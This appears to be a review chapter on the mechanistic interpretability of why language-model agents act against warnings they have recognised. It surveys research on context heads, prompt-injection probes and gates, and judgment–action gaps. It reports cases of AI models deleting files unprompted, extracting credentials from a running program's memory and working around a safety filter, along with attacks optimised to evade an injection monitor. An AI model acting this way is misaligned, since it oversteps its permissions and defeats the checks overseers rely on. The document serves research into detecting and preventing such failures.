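Most circuit studies of conflict have used prompts containing a statement that contradicts a fact the model learned in training. In 2024, Jin and colleagues traced such conflicts to a small set of attention heads in the later layers. They drew the basic distinction between memory heads, which promote the learned answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. By pruning heads, they changed which source a model relied on without retraining it.

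In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied how instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, affects these heads. They compared the base and tuned versions of three small models. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and an unfinished sentence about the same fact for the model to complete. In a second set of prompts, a short passage supported the false claim with invented details. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the false claim.

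| Model | Single sentence, base | Single sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models far more resistant to a bare false sentence, but not much more resistant to a detailed passage. A tuned model might therefore dismiss the note about the archive, because "under legal hold, only copy" is also a bare claim. But the models had learned Messi's real sport in training, and no model has learned whether this archive is under legal hold. With no memory to contradict the note, a tuned model may be less likely to dismiss it.

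The important heads were mostly the same before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues used gradients to estimate how far a small change in each head's output would move the model from one answer to the other, then ranked the heads by this estimate. With the single-sentence prompts, eight or nine of the top ten heads in each base model were also in the top ten of its tuned version. The researchers conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads act rather than building a new circuit.

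Ablation provides evidence that these heads matter. Suppressing only five context heads reduced how often the base models followed the false claim by 31 to 83 percentage points. In the tuned models, the drop was 10 to 34 points, partly because they rarely followed the claim to begin with. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. Suppressing five memory heads had a less clear effect. It raised the rate by 4 to 25 points, and in Llama some random sets raised it by as much.

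The connections between heads were less stable than the heads. Of the connections ranked in the top 50 in either the base or the tuned version, Llama's two versions shared 61% and Qwen's shared 39%, though other cut-offs gave different figures. Pandere and colleagues argue that tools calibrated on base models should carry over to tuned ones. This is plausible for interventions on these heads, but a probe or steering vector depends on the whole residual stream, which can change even when the important heads stay the same. The experiments used no chat template, so the tuned models had none of the role tags that distinguish user messages from tool outputs in real use.

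Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used prompts closer to an agent's reading of a document. In extractive question answering, the answer appears word for word in the text. The researchers built one set of 1,000 questions that the model had to answer from an altered document, for example one that moved Seattle's Space Needle to New York. In another set, they replaced the answer in the document with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model had to rely on memory. They then copied activations from a corrupted run into a normal one and gave each component g the score

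score(g) = 1 − p(answer | g patched)

A high score means that the patch made the original answer improbable. When the model answered from the document, patching about ten heads together was enough for an average score above 0.95. When it answered from memory, the same procedure took more than 30 heads, and the feedforward layers mattered more. But the score has no baseline, so a component with no effect still scores above zero if the model was not fully certain of its answer.

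Some heads in the document circuit attend to the answer precisely enough that Basu and colleagues could use a single head to identify where an answer came from. But these heads also attended strongly to the answer in the document when the model answered from memory. Similarly, an agent could delete the archive even if one of its heads attends closely to "legal hold".

### Irrelevant text that weakens the evidence

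A warning in an agent's context usually sits among many unrelated lines. Kukreja and colleagues studied how irrelevant text weakens an answer, mainly in base models of about seven billion parameters. Adding the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though it names no other city. A false sentence naming Munich as the capital lowered the logit by 2.6, and a true one naming Berlin raised it by 4.8.

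To find the heads involved, the researchers gave each head an intrusion score, which is the average over many prompts of

a(h) × max(0, DLA(h, without the text) − DLA(h, with the text))

Here a(h) is the head's total attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and DLA is its direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer. The computer-related content that high-scoring heads copy only slightly lowers support for "Berlin". Support falls mainly because these heads contribute less information from the question. Attention shares must add up to one, so attention to the new sentence leaves less for everything else. Hundreds of unrelated file names could reduce the legal-hold note's influence in the same way, even though none of them contradicts it.

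Kukreja and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position to the context in about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text, averaged over four arithmetic and question-answering tasks. Blocking removes the unwanted content and also amplifies the head's remaining contributions, because the head redistributes its attention. If a head gave 60% of its attention to the blocked text, its remaining contributions grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

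The choice of heads mattered. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also carry useful evidence, recovered only 30.5%. An operator also has to specify which positions to block, since the method doesn't judge relevance. Blocking the whole directory listing would cut these heads off from the note as well as the file names.

When the researchers restored the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle layers to their values without the irrelevant text, they recovered 41–90% of the lost support for the correct answer. Blocking the same heads' direct attention from the last position to the text recovered very little, so much of the interference must have reached these heads indirectly, through other positions or earlier layers. Restoring the outputs also removed 45–87% of the benefit of helpful text, so it isn't a practical defence.

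### An instruction that chooses between two sources

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers to a question, and told the models which of the two to rely on. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

The researchers blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time. To block a link, they set its score to minus infinity before the head converted its scores into shares, which made that share zero. They measured the effect as

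I = sign(p′(instructed) − p(instructed)) × KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities before and after blocking the link, rescaled to cover only the answers that the two sources support. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A negative value means the link had been helping the model follow the instruction.

Blocking the links from the image or text to the generated answer made little difference. Blocking their links to the instruction made the model much less likely to follow it, as did blocking the links from the instruction to the answer in the deep layers. The evidence therefore appears to reach the answer through the instruction's tokens. Blocking the links to a neighbouring instruction about output format had minimal effect, so the tokens' position near the end of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

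Zhang and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the model selects a source, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at earlier layers. When the model ultimately followed the instruction, the early layers favoured the correct source about half the time, no better than chance, while the deep layers favoured it more than 95% of the time. Early attention layers strengthened both answers about equally, and a few heads in the deep layers then strengthened the one the instruction called for.

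Zeroing the outputs of 40 of these heads at the instruction tokens, about 5% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cut compliance with instructions to use the text by around 60 percentage points. Zeroing 40 random heads changed little. The damage was fairly specific, since removing 30 of the selected heads lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 68.3% to 66.9%. Amplifying 30 of the heads made the model follow the instruction in up to about 60% of cases where it had previously failed.

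The same mechanism can't work in the same way on the archive prompt because the order is different. Attention heads read only earlier positions, so the tokens of the user's request can't collect information from the directory listing that follows. The model has to combine the request and the note later, perhaps at the note itself, at the tag that ends the listing, or at the last position. The instructions also differ in purpose. Zhang and colleagues tell the model which source to trust, whereas the user who asks for the deletion doesn't mention the note.

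In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each head's attention on matched prompts with and without a conflict between the system prompt and the user. The heads that changed most were concentrated in layers 19–23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18–22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They call these middle layers, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so the result is compatible with the model resolving the conflict fairly late. The result is also only a correlation. Changing the words of a prompt changes attention in any case, and the heads that change most may not be the ones that determine how the model resolves the conflict.

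### Heads that register an attack and heads that predict obedience

An instruction planted in a tool output poses the opposite problem to the legal-hold note, because the model should give it less control over the action. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained the two probes mentioned earlier, one for the presence of such an instruction and one for whether the model will obey it. Both probes use only attention from the last prompt token. For each head, they receive the ratio

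ρ(h) = attention to the developer's instructions / (attention to those instructions + attention to the data)

A value near 1 means the head attends mostly to the developer's instructions, and a value near 0 means it attends mostly to the document or other data. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task. The obedience probe used 100–300 heads, most of which the presence probe did not use. On another model, the obedience probe's heads were also deeper in the network than the presence probe's. Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injected instruction and obeying it are separate internal phenomena.

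The head counts probably exaggerate this separation. A penalty limits how many heads each probe uses, and the researchers set it at 1,200 for the presence probe and 20 for the obedience probe. The two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, but this is also weak evidence of separation, because a vector with ten non-zero entries among more than a thousand will be nearly perpendicular to most others. The presence probe's poor record at predicting obedience, described earlier, is better evidence.

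Attention to the planted text may not cause the model to obey, either. In one test, an attacker optimised the planted text to lower the obedience probe's score. Of 50 attacks, 45 succeeded against the undefended model, and BASIS missed 12 of those 45. A model can evidently obey a planted instruction without showing the attention pattern the probe uses to detect obedience.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, intervened on attention directly. They added learned gates that determine how much each head attends to trusted and untrusted text. For a head that gives position j the score s(j), the new share of attention is

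α(j) = gate(j) × exp(s(j)) / Σ gate(k) × exp(s(k))

The sum runs over all positions k, and each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the text is trusted. Training changed only the gates, which total 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B. In one test, the most successful of the automated attackers trained to write injections succeeded 97% of the time against the original model and 10% of the time against the gated one.

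Most of the gates made heads attend less to untrusted text, but a minority made them attend more. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model recognise attacks. They tested each group of gates separately by having GPT-OSS-20B summarise emails that contained planted instructions and flag any such instructions it found.

| Gates in use | Followed the planted instruction (%) | Flagged it (%) |
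|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 11.03 |
| Only gates that turn heads away from untrusted text | 0.31 | 3.60 |
| Only gates that turn heads towards untrusted text | 0.32 | 28.20 |
| All | 0.37 | 3.11 |

The results support their suspicion, since the gates that increased attention to untrusted text more than doubled the detection rate. But the complete defence made the model flag fewer attacks than it did without any gates, so although users would be safer from planted instructions, they would be less likely to hear about them.

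The gates respond to a text's source, not its meaning, so they might weaken a true warning as well as a planted command. Shilov and colleagues intend the model to keep using untrusted text as information, and it completed ordinary tasks about as well as before on several benchmarks. However, their security tests used attackers' commands and did not test whether the model would still give a legal-hold note the same weight. The gates also show how a modified model can resist an attack, but an unmodified model may do so differently.

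### Attribution graphs

Patching and ablation usually test components one at a time or in small groups. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw the whole chain of influence behind a single output. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's feedforward parts that expresses their work as sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. Every feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node in the graph, as do the input tokens and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

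edge(s → t) = activation(s) × w(s → t)

where w(s → t) is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Researchers then remove the weak edges until the graph is small enough to read.

Some features have an obvious effect on the output, such as making the model more likely to write a particular number. If a model wrongly answered 48 to an arithmetic question, a graph might show that the answer came mostly through a "say 48" feature. The edges into that feature would indicate whether the model's calculation or something else in the prompt had activated it. In the archive example, a graph might lead from "legal hold" to a feature for forbidden actions, and from there to the model's question to the user.

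Researchers calculate the connections with each head's attention fixed at its values from the original run. A graph can therefore show what a head carried from the note, but not why the head attended to it. When an agent overlooks a warning, that reason may be exactly what an investigator wants to know. The substitute also reproduces the model imperfectly, and the difference appears in the graph as error nodes that have no interpretation.

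Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three methods that the company tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour: attribution graphs, sparse-autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. One of the card's case studies covers misrepresented tool results, which would be serious in the archive case. An agent could read the listing correctly and then tell the user that it contained no restrictions. An attribution graph of that false statement might help an investigator find out whether the note had no influence on it, or had some influence but less than the model's expectation of an ordinary listing.

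### From short prompts to agent runs

Many of these experiments use short prompts, small models and single-token answers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to an agent working on live websites. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and received a list of the available actions at every step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

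The researchers could not trace these errors to a small set of components. Their most successful combined intervention strengthened every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feedforward output of layers 22–24. It corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% and spoiled 7%, so the residual stream contained a direction that could change the outcome.

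When Aghzal and colleagues changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the steering lost much of its effect. Circuits may be just as sensitive to wording and layout. Heads that pass on "under legal hold" from a directory listing might not pass on "do not delete, litigation pending" from an email. Finding out would require testing several versions of a warning.

Activation patching was hard to apply because it needs two runs that differ in a single respect, and the valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after a single step. Corrupting the action list did not always remove the information either, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had already used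 the same page element and could recover it from its own history.

None of these studies traces how a model weighs a warning against an instruction over a long agent run. The archive would be an easier place to start than a live website, because a researcher could stop the run just before the decision and change only the note and any place where the agent had repeated the warning in its own words. As in attribution, patching could miss the heads that carried the warning if those repetitions were left unchanged.

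## Why a recognised danger may not govern the action

An agent could read the legal-hold note, carry its content to the position where the next action begins, and still delete the archive. If asked whether the deletion was safe, the same model might correctly say no. Behavioural tests can measure how often this gap between judgment and action occurs, but explaining it requires looking inside the model.

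One possible explanation is that the model concludes the deletion is unsafe when asked, but this conclusion is absent from its activations, or much weaker, when it chooses a tool call. The other is that the conclusion is still present but has little effect on the choice. Training the model to represent dangers more strongly might help if the first explanation is right. It would achieve little if the second is right, because the problem would be the weak connection between the representation and the action.

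### One scenario, two prompts

Chen and colleagues tested both explanations in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They built 240 scenarios set in a simulated workspace, 20 in each of 12 families, covering topics such as data retention, consent, code review and approval. Each scenario gives the model a task, a list of facts and some tools. In the version most relevant here, the target action would work but a stated policy forbids it, such as deleting an archive under legal hold.

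The researchers presented every scenario in two ways. A judgment prompt asks whether the target action should get the label ALLOW or BLOCK, and an action prompt asks for the next tool call. Each prompt has its own margin. The action margin is the one defined earlier, applied to the forbidden action, and the judgment margin is

judgment margin = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

The models were Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, all open-weight. They were tested on 60 scenarios from families not used in training. Qwen correctly judged the action to be blocked but still preferred it in 16 scenarios, Mistral in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

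### The information survives

To test for information loss, Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from judgment prompts and applied it unchanged to activations from action prompts. They used a separate set of 120 scenarios and removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK and any explicit statement that an action was safe or unsafe. They also tested the probe on families it had not seen in training.

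The probe still ranked unsafe cases above safe ones most of the time. Its AUC at the last prompt token was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These are the best results over all layers, so they slightly overstate the probe's performance, but they are still strong evidence against the idea that the information disappears.

A probe moved from one prompt to the other needs a new threshold. In a separate check at layer 48 of Qwen, the probe's AUC was 1.000, but its balanced accuracy with the original threshold was 50%. Accuracy was low because the change of prompt had shifted all the scores to one side of the threshold, though they were still in the right order. Adjusting the threshold raised balanced accuracy to 97.2%. If a company calibrated a monitor by asking its agent about risks and then used it while the agent worked, the monitor could flag every action or none.

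### Changing the judgment without changing the action

The second explanation needs an intervention. The gradient of a margin with respect to the activations is the direction in which a small change raises that margin fastest, so its negative lowers the margin fastest. Chen and colleagues computed two such directions:

judgment direction = −gradient of the judgment margin (pushes the verdict towards BLOCK)

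action direction = −gradient of the action margin (pushes the choice away from the forbidden action)

The researchers averaged each direction over the training scenarios, then added it to the residual stream at the last prompt token of the 60 test scenarios. Both directions had the same length in the test on the action margin. In the table, positive numbers are shifts towards safety.

| Model and layer | Judgment direction, effect on judgment margin | Judgment direction, effect on action margin | Action direction, effect on action margin | Ratio of the two action effects, ignoring sign |
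|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 32 | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, layer 24 | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The judgment direction strongly changed the verdict but hardly changed the action, and in Gemma the small change went the wrong way. The ratio stayed below 11% at every strength the researchers tried.

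The action direction was bound to do better on the action margin, because Chen and colleagues derived it from that margin. A fairer comparison is with a random direction. If effects add linearly, a random direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions (the size of the activations in Qwen and Mistral) would typically have about 1.4% of the action direction's effect. By this rough estimate, the judgment direction influences the action about as much as a random direction would.

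The two prompts are run separately, so a judgment in one can't influence the action in the other. Chen and colleagues therefore also put the judgment and the action in a single text, where the line "Safety judgment: BLOCK" comes before the request for a final action. Adding the judgment direction just before the word BLOCK shifted the judgment margin by 4.2 in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral. The later action margin shifted by less than 0.002 in every model, which they could not distinguish from the effect of a random vector. Adding the action direction just before the action shifted the action margin by 0.044 to 0.212.

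The researchers kept the word BLOCK in the text whatever they did to the activations. The experiment therefore isolates any influence that bypasses the written verdict, but it also prevents a changed judgment from affecting the later action in the most obvious way, by changing that verdict.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues swapped whole residual-stream vectors instead of using computed directions. Each scenario had a twin that was identical except that its policy allowed the action, and they replaced the vector just before the verdict with the twin's. With the written verdict fixed, the swaps had no measurable effect on the action in any model. But they also hardly changed the judgment, whose margin moved by 0.02 in Qwen and by 0.06 and 0.41 in the other two models, probably because the later layers still had access to the policy in the scenario text. The test is therefore weak evidence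 about whether the verdict affects the action.

In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped the verdict. When the researchers wrote the new verdict into the text, the action margin moved by 0.135, compared with almost nothing when the verdict stayed the same.

### How far the two kinds of control overlap

Chen and colleagues compared subspaces because an average direction could miss a connection that involves several directions. They collected the judgment gradients from many scenarios and found the 16 perpendicular directions that best captured them. The judgment-control subspace consists of all weighted sums of these directions. They built an action-control subspace in the same way from the action gradients.

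To compare two subspaces, one first finds the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. The next pair is the closest that is perpendicular to the first, and so on. With 16 pairs, the overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₁₆) / 16

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, which gives an angle of 0°, and their remaining directions are at 90°, so their overlap is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of 16 divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.3% in these models.

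| Model and layer | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 24 | 0.87% | 0.31% |
| Qwen, layer 32 | 2.50% | 0.31% |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 3.28% | 0.30% |
| Gemma, layer 48 | 7.13% | 0.30% |

Noisy estimates would also produce a low overlap, so the researchers split the training scenarios into halves and computed each subspace once from each half. The two versions of the judgment subspace overlapped by 47–53%, and the two versions of the action subspace by 42–55%. Judgment and action subspaces from different halves overlapped by only 1.7–4.7%, so noise can't account for most of the difference.

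Chen and colleagues split the action direction into a part inside the judgment subspace and a part perpendicular to it, rescaled both to the same length, and tested each one. The perpendicular part shifted Mistral's action margin by 0.0240, almost the same as the whole action direction (0.0238). This was nearly inevitable, because removing 16 of 5,120 dimensions leaves most vectors nearly unchanged. The part inside the judgment subspace shifted Mistral's margin by 0.0113, nearly half the effect of the whole direction. Its effect was about a tenth of the perpendicular part's in Qwen and a seventh in Gemma. The judgment subspace therefore contains directions that can move the action, at least in Mistral, but the direction that changes the verdict most does not move it.

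Overlap is also a poor guide to shared function. At layer 48 of Gemma, where the subspaces overlap most, the action direction had almost no effect on the action. Adding Gemma's action direction to judgment prompts moved the verdict towards ALLOW in all 60 cases, even though the same vector made Gemma less likely to take a forbidden action.

### A written verdict does move the action

Chen and colleagues also wrote a verdict into the action prompt. Changing "Safety judgment: ALLOW" to "Safety judgment: BLOCK" shifted the action margin towards safety by 0.132 in Qwen, 0.099 in Gemma and 0.152 in Mistral. These shifts were larger than those the action direction produced in the main test. Also adding the judgment direction to the activations changed the margin by at most about 0.01.

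So these models do respond to judgments, provided the judgment is in the text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a written judgment as new input, while the internal state that produced it doesn't affect later computation in the same way. The design of a transformer makes this plausible. A written word passes through every layer, and each layer at every later position can attend to it. An edit at layer 32 can affect only the layers above, and it reaches later positions only if attention heads in those layers carry it there.

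Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar contrast in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. They told the model, in a sentence added to its reasoning, that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched when its first-choice move had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the first-choice move in 9.6% of cases.

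Changes to the activations worked much less well. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. At the best layer, replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that these failures don't prove that the model ignores the information at those positions.

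The contrast may help explain why the verifier that Tang and colleagues tested worked so well, since it turned the model's judgment into a message that the agent had to answer. A verdict in the text still doesn't guarantee a safe action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents 219 cases, even under prompts that stressed safety, in which models refused a request in words but carried it out through tool calls. A refusal written alongside a tool call evidently affects the call less than a BLOCK label that a researcher places before the model chooses.

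### Knowing the better move and making the worse one

The gap may not be specific to safety. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary decisions, in which one permitted action is better than another. In one task, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent searches and clicks until it buys something, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 according to how well the purchase fits the request.

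The researchers gave each action a value for how well things should go after it. In the grid, this value depends on how many steps would remain to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. The shop has no formula for this, so they had the model continue from each candidate click 40 times and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to read these values from activations recorded before the model generated anything.

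| Task and model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B chose the best move in about 41% of states while the probe identified it in about 98%, so nearly every disagreement had to favour the probe. This makes the lopsided figures weak evidence. A more informative test compares the probe's accuracy in states where the model chose well and in states where it chose badly. In the shop, the probe was right in about 83% of the states where Qwen2.5-7B chose well and about 86% of those where it chose badly. The model's mistakes therefore don't coincide with gaps in the information that a probe can recover.

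### Natural value transport

Luo and colleagues first tried to improve the model's choices by steering along the probe's direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. They then used natural value transport, which predicts how the activations change when the values change, rather than predicting values from activations as a probe does.

In the grid, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair they recorded the change in activations, Δh, and the change in the probe's estimates of the four moves' values, Δv. They then fitted a matrix B so that

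Δh ≈ B Δv

To steer the model, they chose a change in value δv that favours the better move over the model's original choice, and added α B δv to the activations, where α sets the strength.

In the shop, each training example compares two products at the same moment, so Δv is a single number. Leaving aside the weights that balance the examples, the solution is

B = Σ Δv Δh / (Σ Δv² + λ)

where λ is a constant that keeps B small. This is an average of the activation differences, in which pairs with a larger difference in value count for more. Like the difference of means, it keeps noisy directions that a probe may ignore but the later layers may depend on.

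In the later layers, these edits shifted the model's preference towards the better action more consistently than probe directions or random vectors of the same length did. Shuffling to break the link between values and activations removed most of the effect.

The researchers then used the probe to pick the better action and natural value transport to push the model towards it throughout an episode. For Qwen2.5-32B in the shop, average reward over 454 episodes rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Rewards also rose from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 30% of episodes, up from 14%, and the other two models improved by 6 and 9 percentage points.

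These gains show that the activations contain enough information to improve the model's choices, but not that the model had already evaluated its options and disregarded the result. The probe was trained on the correct answers, which the model never saw, so some of the improvement comes from that extra training. In the grid, the controller also replaced impossible moves with valid ones, which may account for part of the increase. The edit also includes everything that tends to change along with value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the model's representation of the map as well as the value of each move, so the edit might work by making the model behave as if there were an obstacle ahead.

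### What a probe finds and what a model uses

Both papers use probes to show that the model has the information, but a probe can succeed for reasons unconnected with the model's decisions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with medical messages. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 45.1% of urgent cases in its written answers, but a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu, Patel and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and behaviour.

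AUC and detection rate measure different things, since only the detection rate depends on a threshold. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only where a message came from would already have an AUC of about 0.83. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 urgent cases that the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 that it had caught. The model may encode urgency but fail to use it, or the probe may have learned something that has little to do with urgency.

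Information can also be readable in so many places that finding it is weak evidence of what drives the output. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, trained probes to tell safe code from vulnerable code. For one kind of flaw, probes on 960 attention heads each reached at least 65% accuracy. They had to switch heads off to find out which ones caused the model to write insecure code.

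In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues described earlier, removing the features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the features it shared with the model, but had less effect on the model's answers. A change in a probe's reading therefore doesn't show that an intervention changed anything the model depends on.

Chen and colleagues' probe is harder to dismiss than most, because it worked on unfamiliar families and without the telltale words. But it may detect only the facts from which the model could conclude that an action is forbidden, not the conclusion itself. An agent that represents "this archive is under legal hold" still has to infer that it shouldn't delete the archive. If it does so only when asked about safety, the gap would be a failure to draw a conclusion, which lies somewhere between the two explanations.

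### Edits at a single position

Chen and colleagues edited one vector at one token. That position clearly matters, since the action direction had an effect there, but the model's judgment could still influence its action through other positions. Timing also matters. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers and produced its refusals in its late layers, along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass had no effect that lasted to the model's output. Okcu and colleagues found that their model had typically settled on its preferred move halfway through its reasoning, so their edits to the final tokens may have come too late.

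Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations at the last token before an answer effectively use only 8 to 15 dimensions in four open-weight models, although the vectors have thousands of entries. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can have a cosine of 0.4 or more by chance. Chen and colleagues' chance level of 0.3% assumes that all dimensions are equally available. If their gradients are concentrated in similarly few dimensions, which they may not be, the small overlap they found could be a coincidence.

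Directions that point apart can still draw on the same information. Reblitz-Richardson copied the moral content of one request into a matched request and measured how much of the full effect on moral judgments and refusals this reproduced. In OLMo-3-7B it reproduced 66% of the effect for judgments and 24% for refusals, although with only 42 pairs of requests the difference is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 79% and 85%, even though the directions for judgment and refusal were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.08). Llama's refusals therefore depend on much the same content as its moral judgments. Refusing a request isn't the same as choosing a tool call, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model separates judgment from action, or to treat perpendicular directions as proof that a model does.

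### From scored choices to real sessions

The action margin in *Says Block, Still Acts* compares a fixed list of tool calls that the model scores without reasoning first. A working agent usually reasons before it acts, which seems to bring its actions closer to what it knows. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its apparent beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. Margins scored without reasoning may therefore exaggerate the gap between what an agent knows and how it acts.

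The scenarios are also artificial. An action counts as "unsafe" if it breaks a policy stated in the prompt, and the main test covers only three held-out families of policy. Gemma preferred the forbidden action in all 60 cases, which suggests that it may not have been weighing the policy at all. It may have tended to choose the tool that the task seemed to call for.

The best evidence from more capable models comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Investigators took internal coding sessions in which the model had acted destructively, for example by deleting files without being asked. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue, so they observed actions rather than scores. Features associated with unsafe or forbidden actions were often active while the model was taking such actions.

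In another session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. While it did this, a feature linked to unsafe and risky code was active. When the investigators strongly amplified this feature, the model described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but this time because the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky option. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

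In this model, a representation of danger can control the action if it is strong enough. This may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because the Anthropic model could write about the danger before it acted. Anthropic found that deliberation made destructive actions less likely, and that the most relevant internal representations were those that encouraged or suppressed deliberation. A recognised danger may influence an agent mainly by leading it to write about the danger, after which it reads what it wrote like any other text. That would fit the strong effect of a written BLOCK, although no experiment has tested this whole sequence.

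The problem persists in a later model. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic's analyses indicate that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while aware that they are transgressive.

A model can be aware that it is breaking a rule without thinking that it is doing something wrong. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model planned a workaround while features for evasion and policy violation were active. Other readings of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. The features tracked that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong. An agent might likewise represent the legal hold and the fact that deletion would violate it, yet go ahead because it believes the user has the authority to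 lift the hold. Strengthening the link between judgment and action wouldn't prevent the deletion, because the agent is already acting on its judgment.

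## Explanations in words, from activation readers to the model's own reasoning

Claims such as the one that Mythos Preview considered its workaround legitimate usually depend on an activation reader, a tool that translates activations into words. An activation reader can describe something nobody thought to ask about, whereas a probe measures only the property it was trained on. A model's written reasoning is also an explanation in words, and anyone with the transcript can read it. If an agent deletes the archive, either source might yield a sentence such as "the user has the authority to lift the hold". An investigator would then want to know whether the agent would have stopped if it hadn't believed this.

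### Three activation readers

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The investigator passes in the activations from a chosen stretch of the transcript and asks, for example, whether the model represents the archive as safe to delete. Anthropic demonstrated the method on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle could extract the word from the model's activations.

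The oracle can itself reason, which makes its answers harder to interpret. If the activations contain "under legal hold", the oracle can work out that deletion is unsafe even if the model under study never drew that conclusion.

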